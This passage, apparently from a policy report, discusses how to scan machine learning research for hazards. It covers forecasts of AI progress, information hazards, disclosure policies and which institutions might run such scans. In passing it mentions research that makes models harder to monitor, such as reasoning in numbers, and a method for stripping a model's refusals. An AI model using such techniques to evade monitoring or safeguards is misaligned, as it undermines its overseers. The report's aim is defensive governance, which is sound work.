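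The proof is an unusually clear sign of how far AI has come, because programs checked it and nobody can dispute that the problem was hard. But it isn't a canary in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense. A useful canary would indicate what is about to become possible, and it is not obvious what the proof opens up. A model doesn't need to prove the Riemann hypothesis before it can break into a power company, and Williams suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

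### How well do experts foresee AI progress?

Canaries depend on experts' judgement, which forecasting contests can partly test. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity and about shorter-term questions that would soon be settled. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

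| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An outcome with a 21% chance happens about one time in five, so any single row proves little. But all four results went the same way. If they had been independent and the superforecasters' numbers had been right, the chance of all four happening would have been:

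0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 32,000, or about 1 in 500 using the experts' numbers. The results were not independent, because a general improvement in language models raises every score, so the real odds were less extreme. Even so, both groups clearly expected slower progress.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was about 50%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many of the forecasters had thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

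The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So general caution about new technology does not fully explain their error about AI.

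Two other findings matter for choosing a panel. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules. It also found almost no relation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views of the long-term risks. An organiser therefore can't settle a disagreement about a distant hazard by deferring to whoever made the best short-term forecasts.

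### Has a standing panel done better?

Answers to one-off surveys shift with the wording of the question and any number mentioned in it, and the people who reply may not be typical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry.

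Three of its questions now have answers, or nearly:

| What the panel forecast | When | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | A model solved one in September 2026 |
| Best score on a hard programming benchmark | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
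| Longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Panel members' reasons for their forecasts are more informative than the percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 claim from Google DeepMind that it was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore the claim or dismiss it as corporate talk, and many pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

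On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution, with a computer-checkable version. An OpenAI model had proved that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The optimists were right about the problem and roughly right about the date, though a different company solved it.

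Some of the low forecasts were less wrong than they look, because they were partly forecasts of the prize committee's timetable. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and many members thought this made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do.

OpenAI's own staff were surprised too. On 1 September they set the model to work on all six remaining problems, and its agents worked for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). If the people who built the system could not foresee the result a week ahead, even a panel that answers questions every month had little chance of predicting the date.

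Forecasts were still inaccurate after the surprise. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was solved almost six weeks before that deadline. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

The programming result needs more caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that a model took weeks to reach the score that the median expert had expected in five years. But a reader points out in a comment below the article that the model solved five of only 15 test problems. The median forecast for 2026 was about two, so the apparent five-year error comes from a difference of three problems.

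The question about task length shows the speed more clearly. The evaluation group METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected that length to increase by 1.9 hours by the end of December. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that it had already increased by 1.6 hours by 8 May.

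Panel members change their minds, but not by much. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Averages also hide wide disagreement. On the Millennium question, a quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter 10% or less. A hazard scan that reported only the median would have left out the forecasts that turned out to be right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

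In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18. These forecasts cover only one period of fast progress, and executives who raise money on their predictions would probably have sounded just as confident in a slow one. Still, the DeepMind claim suggests that a scan should record what insiders say is close, with a date, and check it later.

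All of these tests concern forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and mostly of when. They don't show whether experts can tell which abilities will be dangerous, and hardly anyone has scored forecasts of that. They also don't show whether canaries could work, since a canary requires experts to predict the order of the milestones but not the dates. Experts can be good at only one of these. The bioengineering panel was right that adaptable vaccine platforms would matter but wrong about the decade. Testing experts on order would be cheap. A panel could publish a map like the one above, with a measurable result for each milestone, and count after three years how many arrows matched the order in which the milestones were reached.

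## What should follow a flag, and can the warning itself do harm?

A flag is only a request for experts to take a closer look. If they are still worried afterward, they have to decide whom to tell and what to ask for. Some of those choices could make matters worse. For example, criminals can read a public warning too.

### How a true warning can cause harm

The problem's usual name, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out, and sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already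 public.

If a paper introduces a cheap method for removing a model's refusals, the working code is a data hazard, and the news that the method exists is an idea hazard. The paper creates both, whether or not anyone scans for it. Scanners add an attention hazard if they put the paper on a public list of the month's most dangerous work.

Such a list could be very useful to an attacker. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary must search through a huge number of options, and defenders who publish their worst weaknesses do much of that searching for him. In the earlier example, finding about 20 hazardous papers among 40,000 took a screening program and 105 hours of reading by specialists, and anyone who saw the finished list could skip that work.

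An intelligence service could run its own scan, so a published list of flagged research would mostly help people with less money and skill. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis and colleagues say that easily discovered information is fairly safe to share if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since they probably have it already. Sharing it is riskier if there are many unskilled attackers who would never have found it themselves. Misuse of AI seems closer to the second case, because running a free program takes little skill.

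Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme illustrates both kinds of danger. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted the group to start the programme, which is an attention hazard. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's deputy leader then copied methods from articles in *Science* and other journals. The group built a crude laboratory but never carried out the anthrax attack it was preparing. Lewis and colleagues also say that Japan developed biological weapons partly because the international ban on them suggested that Western powers thought they worked. Both examples depend on judging other people's motives, so they show that attention hazards are plausible but not how common they are.

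Hiding a warning can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A public list with some entries blacked out would probably draw attention to those entries.

Attention hazards matter much less for research that makes AI harder to oversee, such as work on models that reason in strings of numbers, because developers are the people who need the warning. Publicity might lead another company to try the method because it is cheap, but most companies would presumably hear of it anyway.

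When the concern is misuse, scanners could publish a warning without the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, has been trying this since July 2025. Within about a week of telling a company about a flaw, it publishes the names of the company and the product, the date of the report and the deadline for a fix. The aim is to alert other firms that build the product into their own. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, calls it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the trial was still running in November 2026.

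A scan could likewise name a broad direction and the defences it calls for, and keep the list of papers private. This would give away somewhat more than Project Zero does, because an attacker who hears that experts consider one kind of attack on AI systems much worse than the rest learns where to start. Attackers learn little from hearing that complex software has one more flaw, since everyone knows that such software has flaws.

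### When anyone can sound the alarm

Several universities, companies and governments might scan the same papers. Suppose ten scanners independently find a dangerous method, publishing the details would be a mistake, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased, because each person's judgement contains some random error and the outcome depends on whoever errs furthest in favour of acting. In the paper's model, if an action's true value is below zero by the size of a typical error, one person has a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. If four people judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

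Requiring agreement helps a great deal. With the same ten scanners:

| Scanners who must favour publishing | Chance of publishing by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.01% |

These figures assume that the scanners' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely if they use the same language model.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each wrongly objects to 10% of harmless papers, together they will block 65% of the harmless papers. Letting any member of a scan block a paper would therefore be about as unreliable as letting any member publish the details.

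Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can pool their information before acting, though sharing it may be the action in dispute. They can allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic person in the group. In the model, four people acting separately should each go ahead only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical estimation error. Or they can defer to a vote, a law or an institution. National laws leave the same problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

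The main objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved history, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an online forum, bases its argument on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures.

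A scan could let any member warn that a direction is dangerous, because the only member who has read the relevant papers might otherwise be outvoted. It could also require two others to agree before anyone publishes details that would help an attacker.

### Six possible responses

The table runs roughly from the mildest response to the strongest.

| Response | Who can do it | Main cost | Does it work once a preprint is public? |
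|---|---|---|---|
| Note and watch | Any scanner | Lost time if the danger is real | Yes |
| Private contact with the authors | Any scanner or a go-between | A few hours and some ill feeling | Partly, since authors can still change later papers and hold back code |
| Defensive research grant | Foundations, governments, companies | Money, and months before any result | Yes |
| Limits on data or code | Whoever holds them, or lawmakers | Slower research and secure computers | Only for material not yet released |
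| Delayed publication | Authors, employers, journals | Lost credit and slower science | No, except for follow-up papers |
| Notice to a government | Anyone | Loss of control over the information | Yes |

Noting and watching is useful only if someone sets a date to look again, or a milestone that would trigger a stronger response.

The best evidence on private contact comes from the reporting of software flaws. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers used to let software companies decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team now gives companies 90 days. If a fix comes in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a fix is nearly ready.

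By July 2025, 95.5% of 2,131 flaws had been fixed under this policy. Since the grace period began in 2015, about 85% have been fixed within the original 90 days. The team has extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines. There is no comparison group, but one company's fixes came 40% faster over seven years.

Coordinated disclosure works for software flaws because the company can fix the flaw and wants to do so before the details come out. Often nobody can fix a research direction, and scanners can't threaten to publish a paper that is already on arXiv. But they could still write to authors privately, ask for something specific and set a date. A neutral go-between might help when authors don't reply or don't trust the scanner. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) describes government guidance that suggests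 such coordinators for software flaws.

Private warnings may soon leave less time to fix a flaw before others learn of it. Anthropic will wait at most 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, instead of 90, before disclosing most flaws it reports from January 2027, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the security expert Himanshu Anand's view that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume that nobody else has. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a recent case in which a developer quietly posted a fix for the Linux operating system and told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. An outsider noticed the change, worked out the flaw and made it public.

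A defensive grant is the only response on the list that gets easier after publication, because more people can read the paper and work on a defence. Lewis and colleagues note, for example, that the mousepox paper prompted work on drugs against smallpox. For models that reason in numbers, a foundation could pay for tools that translate the numbers back into words. However, a public call for proposals creates a small attention hazard.

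The most detailed plan for limiting access comes from biology. After a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) then proposed restricting a narrow set of pathogen data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that the researchers endorsed this framework, but the paper's abstract mentions only their endorsement of the earlier, more general call. Four of the paper's 12 authors had joined that call.

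*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of restriction for biological data. The vast majority of data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. At level 1, which includes the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, the data's keepers would log who used it. Users would have to prove their identity at level 2 and get approval for each use at level 3. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave.

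Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals and plants, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. But when some of the proposal's authors trained it further on human viruses, its predictions improved. Leaving data out therefore offers little protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it, which is why the proposal covers only new data.

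In machine learning, similar limits could apply to a trained model or a collection of successful attacks. They would do little about reasoning in numbers, because the hazard is an idea that a researcher can explain in a short talk.

Delaying publication requires someone to notice the danger before the preprint appears, so it falls mainly to researchers and their employers. Atanda and colleagues wrote their framework for a biosecurity centre at RAND, an American research organisation. Researchers complete a 10-question form before a project, which usually takes less than half an hour, and a 16-question form soon after it starts, which takes about an hour. They repeat both before publishing. Scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact then lead to one of four recommendations:

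- publish as normal
- publish without the hazardous methods or data
- share the results only with selected people
- do not do the research

For example, a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 would mean leaving out the methods. Atanda and colleagues warn that the scores are crude for rare disasters, because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance get the same likelihood score. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 100 at a 0.01% chance and 10,000 at a 1% chance. RAND has tried the questions in an exercise and on some of its own projects, which shows that people can use them but not that they prevent harm.

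A warning to a government is hard to take back. One expert Atanda and colleagues consulted said it is very difficult to control information after a government has it. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

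Officials may also keep a warning from the people who could act on it. *Policy Pulse* (2026) criticises a June 2026 US executive order for encouraging AI companies to notify the government in advance without giving them a route for telling defenders. Scanners who warn a government should probably warn the people who can fix the problem at the same time.

### The case against flagging

False positives would be common. In the earlier example, about 48 harmless papers a year would remain on the list even after two rounds of specialist reading. If each paper has four authors, publishing the list would wrongly label the work of nearly 200 people a year as hazardous.

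Some researchers would avoid flagged subjects, including people who would have worked on defences. Bostrom describes a similar effect in subjects that attract cranks, where able researchers stay away to protect their reputations. One safeguard is to let each flag expire after, say, a year unless someone renews it with new evidence. Expiry would also remove mistakes that nobody bothers to challenge. The closest practice in regular use is Project Zero's deadline, which ends secrecy automatically. Project Zero has made few exceptions, which suggests that an organisation can keep to automatic dates, but this doesn't show whether an expired flag would restore anyone's reputation.

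Authors also need a way to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed response times and appeals to a neutral body, partly because of problems at the US National Institutes of Health. Its committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and their decisions are hard or impossible to appeal. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at blocking disfavoured research. Other US regulators, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, already offer independent appeals. But an appeal against a public flag may come too late to save an author's reputation, so scanners should contact authors before publishing a flag and name the research direction instead of the people.

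Scanners may also be quicker to suspect foreign laboratories than those in their own country. They could hide names and institutions from the first reader, much as the biosecurity panels hide who proposed each issue, but anyone can easily look up a preprint's authors. Publishing error rates by country would be a better check. If later review cleared 60% of the flagged papers from China and 30% of those from the US, the scanners would have been too quick to flag Chinese work. Rules that bind only one country cause a different problem, since the research can move elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues think their plan can work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules.

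Secrecy can slow defenders, as it probably did with a supposedly new botulinum toxin. In 2013 its discoverers reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it, and withheld its genetic sequence for that reason. Lewis and colleagues point out that this severely limited the number of groups that could develop a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Wider sharing would probably have exposed the false alarm sooner. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak.

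The last worry is that people will use flags against rivals or research they dislike. A company could flag a competitor's cheaper training method as a danger to oversight, and it might be right. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want decisions made by a body that neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them. Project Zero has a similar conflict of interest because it belongs to Google and often reports flaws in Apple's products. It normally lets only its own team read reports before disclosure. If a company refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the report with an assessment of the company's response, so outsiders can judge the dispute.

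Project Zero also publishes how often companies meet its deadlines. A scan could publish how often its flags turn out to be wrong, which would expose anyone who kept flagging competitors without good reason. A software flaw is fairly easy to confirm, but a research direction may look harmless for years before it causes trouble, as GPT-2's did. In the meantime, a scan could publish how often a second, independent reader disagrees with its flags.

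## Who should own this work in machine learning?

Somebody has to run the scan, get specialists to review what it flags, answer authors who object, and decide whom to warn. No organisation appears to do all of this for machine learning. The obvious candidates are the research conferences, arXiv, the AI companies, public bodies and independent research groups.

Suppose a team gets a large model to reason well in strings of numbers. The owner of a scan would need to see the work, which is hard to arrange if the team belongs to a company and has published nothing. It would need the technical skill to tell whether the result matters, and enough independence to say so when the team's employer disagrees. It would have to work quickly, because a product might be only months away. It would have to keep secrets, since companies won't share unpublished work with an organisation that leaks, and some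 of the scan's warnings would help attackers. It would also need the authority to make somebody act, or a reliable way to reach someone who has that authority.

The need to see research early can conflict with the needs for independence and authority. Employees of the companies doing the most important research see it early, but they are also the least independent. Researchers may also stop talking candidly to an organisation that can block their work.

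### The conferences

Machine learning researchers usually publish their best work at conferences rather than in journals. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, began requiring each paper to discuss its possible good and bad effects on society. It also let reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns. Twenty-two ethics reviewers assessed the 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The organisers rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally, according to their account quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021).

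NeurIPS moved to a checklist the next year but kept the ethics review. Ethics reviewers now describe a flagged paper's risks and suggest ways to reduce them. NeurIPS (2026) asks each reviewer to read up to five papers, and the reviewers' advice isn't binding. The committee that judges technical merit makes the decision and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. The conference does not publish the flags.

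The NeurIPS ethics review process has grown quickly. The table uses the organisers' figures, which come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and the conference's later summaries (NeurIPS, 2023, 2024, 2025).

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
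|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not given | Not given | 641 |

The 2022 count is uncertain because that year's organisers reported 500 flags, while the next year's organisers put it at 474. Nishi and colleagues found that flags at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

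The best argument for giving this work to conferences is that several specialists already read every submission. No other candidate has so many trained readers. If each paper flagged at NeurIPS in 2024 had received two ethics reviews, each ethics reviewer would have written about five, a reasonable load for a volunteer. Authors also have a strong incentive to answer questions while their paper is under review.

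But most of these flags have little to do with hazardous research directions. In the 2023 main track, reviewers flagged 76 of 395 papers (19%) for inappropriate applications or impact, the category closest to misuse. NeurIPS reports this as 21%, apparently because it divided by the previous year's total. Bias and privacy drew more flags. ICML, another leading conference, lists concerns such as systems that infer employees' emotions or sort people by race. These problems are worth catching, but none of the NeurIPS categories obviously covers research that makes AI harder to oversee.

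A checklist on misuse would fill only part of this gap. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues wrote one for language processing conferences in *Thorny Roses* (2023), after surveying researchers in 2022. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use at least somewhat important to their research, but when asked how they prevented misuse, the most common answer was that they did nothing (31.8%). The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but a prompt would probably help some of these researchers. However, Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as malicious reuse and deliberately exclude unintended harm. An author whose method made a model's reasoning unreadable could therefore complete the checklist honestly without mentioning this effect.

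Reviewers also disagree about what to flag. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Flagging at random would have put about 0.6 papers on both lists, on average. Alpha, the agreement measure used earlier for language models, is about 0.11, which is very low.

The committees either flagged many papers that did not deserve it or missed many that did. If every flag had been right and the committees had missed papers independently of each other, about 169 of the 882 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 3) would have deserved a flag, and the committees together would have found only 42. The estimate of 169 seems too high, and the ethics reviewers' verdicts suggest that many flags were undeserved. Among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and the reviewers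 disagreed in another 26%. Bengio and colleagues report that some reviewers flagged papers only because the results were badly presented.

The organisers also searched for words such as "surveillance" and for datasets that their creators had withdrawn, and found real misses this way. Such a search would be much less useful for a new research direction.

Flagging a paper often has mild consequences. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, all of which the authors met, and rejected one. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs a similar process for language research. Its *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) describes 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. The ethics committee recommended rejecting four.

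Attacks on language models were one of the three main themes in ACL's reviews. The ethics chairs advised authors to tell the affected companies about a weakness before publishing it and to give them time to fix it. This advice is useful, and reviewers can give it without predicting the future of the field. It may be the most practical step conferences can take against hazards now.

To test whether flags change research, Nishi and colleagues followed ICLR papers that were flagged and then rejected or withdrawn. They found 446 whose authors later made a new version public.

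| What changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the research itself stayed the same. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One author compared review to a "coin flip". The study may underestimate the effect of flags because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned after being flagged, or overestimate it because some of the 76 teams could have changed their methods for other reasons. Most of the flags were not about hazards in the sense used here, and authors might take a warning about a weapon more seriously than one about consent forms.

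Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the concern remains. They also suggest an ethics review before the full paper. An early review could work for a planned experiment on people, but a team working on a new training method may not know what it has produced until the experiment is over.

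The biggest weakness of conference review is its timing, as it was for the journals in the H5N1 case, and even a rejection may achieve little. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) reports interviews with people involved in ethics review at computer-security conferences. A common objection to rejecting papers was that authors could publish them elsewhere. The interviewees still thought the right to reject was essential, and one hoped that less prestigious conferences would eventually adopt the same standards.

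Reviewers could also use ethics to block research they dislike. *The Ethics Board* warns that there is "a fine line" between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers because of their research questions.

### arXiv

Hundreds of volunteers check whether submissions to arXiv are scholarly and in the right category. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator may screen 10 papers in about 10 minutes on a typical day. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. ArXiv's published list of example reasons to decline a paper, which isn't exhaustive, includes plagiarism, missing references and lack of originality, but not danger.

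arXiv could add danger to its checks. The biology preprint server bioRxiv already screens submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. arXiv sees papers before the public does, and its moderators must keep submissions confidential. It left Cornell University in July 2026 to become an independent non-profit, and it has no AI product to sell. For speed and early sight of papers, it is better placed than any conference.

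If arXiv's volunteer moderators spent one extra minute on each of October's 42,000 papers, it would take about 700 hours, or a little over two hours each if divided among 300 moderators. That would double the time they spend on each paper, when arXiv is already limiting submissions because its staff and moderators can't keep up. A minute would also be too short to judge most hazards. For example, a moderator would notice a claim of faster reasoning but not that the method could make a powerful model unreadable.

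Danger is also harder to prove than the faults arXiv punishes now. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that arXiv suspends authors for unchecked AI output only when there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, but experts could argue for a year about whether a research direction is hazardous. If arXiv refused a paper during such a dispute, the author would reasonably want to know why.

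False alarms would also do harm. If moderators wrongly held back 1% of submissions, they would delay about 420 harmless papers a month, some of them on defences. A rejected author could post the paper on a personal website the same afternoon, with a note that arXiv considered it too dangerous. The note would create an attention hazard, and anyone could still read the paper.

arXiv would be more useful as a supplier to a scan than as its owner. It could ask authors at submission whether they had found a security flaw and told the people who could fix it. It could also run a screening program on new papers before posting them. Passing unpublished papers to an outside team would require a change of rules, since moderators may not share what they see, and authors would probably have to consent. Waiting until arXiv posts the papers would avoid this problem and cost the scan only a few days.

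### The AI companies

The largest AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, and several publish frameworks that set out which results would require more safeguards. Some also review papers before publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI, mainly to protect its competitive position. A company that can do this could also delay papers because they are dangerous.

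Companies know far more about their own research than outsiders do. Suppose an engineer finds in January that a large model reasons well in numbers rather than words, and the company releases it in November without publishing a paper. People scanning from outside would get no warning. The engineer's colleagues could discuss the problem in January, test whether they could still monitor the model, and change the design before spending most of the money. They also know the code, routinely keep secrets, and can stop their own project without government permission.

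AI companies that did this work would be judging themselves. If having a model reason in numbers instead of words halved the cost of running it, the executives who decided whether it was too hard to monitor would also be responsible for cutting costs. They might make a sound decision, but outsiders would have little reason to trust it.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for employees to take concerns outside the company. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

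The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluation group METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Korbak and Balesni are also the first two names on the 2025 joint statement that asked developers to keep reasoning readable.

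The public evidence does not settle who is right, but both accounts are bad news for a scan that depends on company employees. If OpenAI's account is correct, three people who worked on safety broke the rules on what they could share, so the rules were either unclear or too strict for them to accept. If the researchers' account is correct, employees could lose their jobs even for contact that was part of their work. Other employees may now keep to themselves the vague worries that the people running a scan most need to hear.

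The law gives limited protection to employees who raise concerns about research directions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who noticed that three internal projects might together make models harder to monitor would have trouble showing that the danger was specific or substantial.

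Companies also know only their own unpublished research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. The agreement could help companies notice that several of them are moving towards the same hazard. But it leaves out universities, non-members and the public, and members have reason not to describe their most promising methods to competitors.

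### Public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It has no statutory power over companies, so it tests models that developers agree to share or that anyone can download. It has strong technical staff, and its tests of AI-run cyberattacks show that it can measure a dangerous ability within weeks of getting a model. It also does and funds safety research, but it does not appear to have published any systematic scan of new papers for hazards.

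The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar role. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The department created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute and changing its mission. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with companies and tests AI systems for threats to national security, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. Assessing competition could include monitoring research, but mainly to learn whether the US is ahead. CAISI cannot order a company to change a model, although the Commerce Department can impose export controls.

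The EU has a more formal process. Article 68 of its AI Act creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI models. It can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or meets the law's conditions for systemic risk, which bring extra duties for the developer. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the company responsible for the model.

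After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and it can fine companies that don't comply. The panel therefore has the clearest public route from expert concern to official action, and it doesn't need a majority of governments to agree first.

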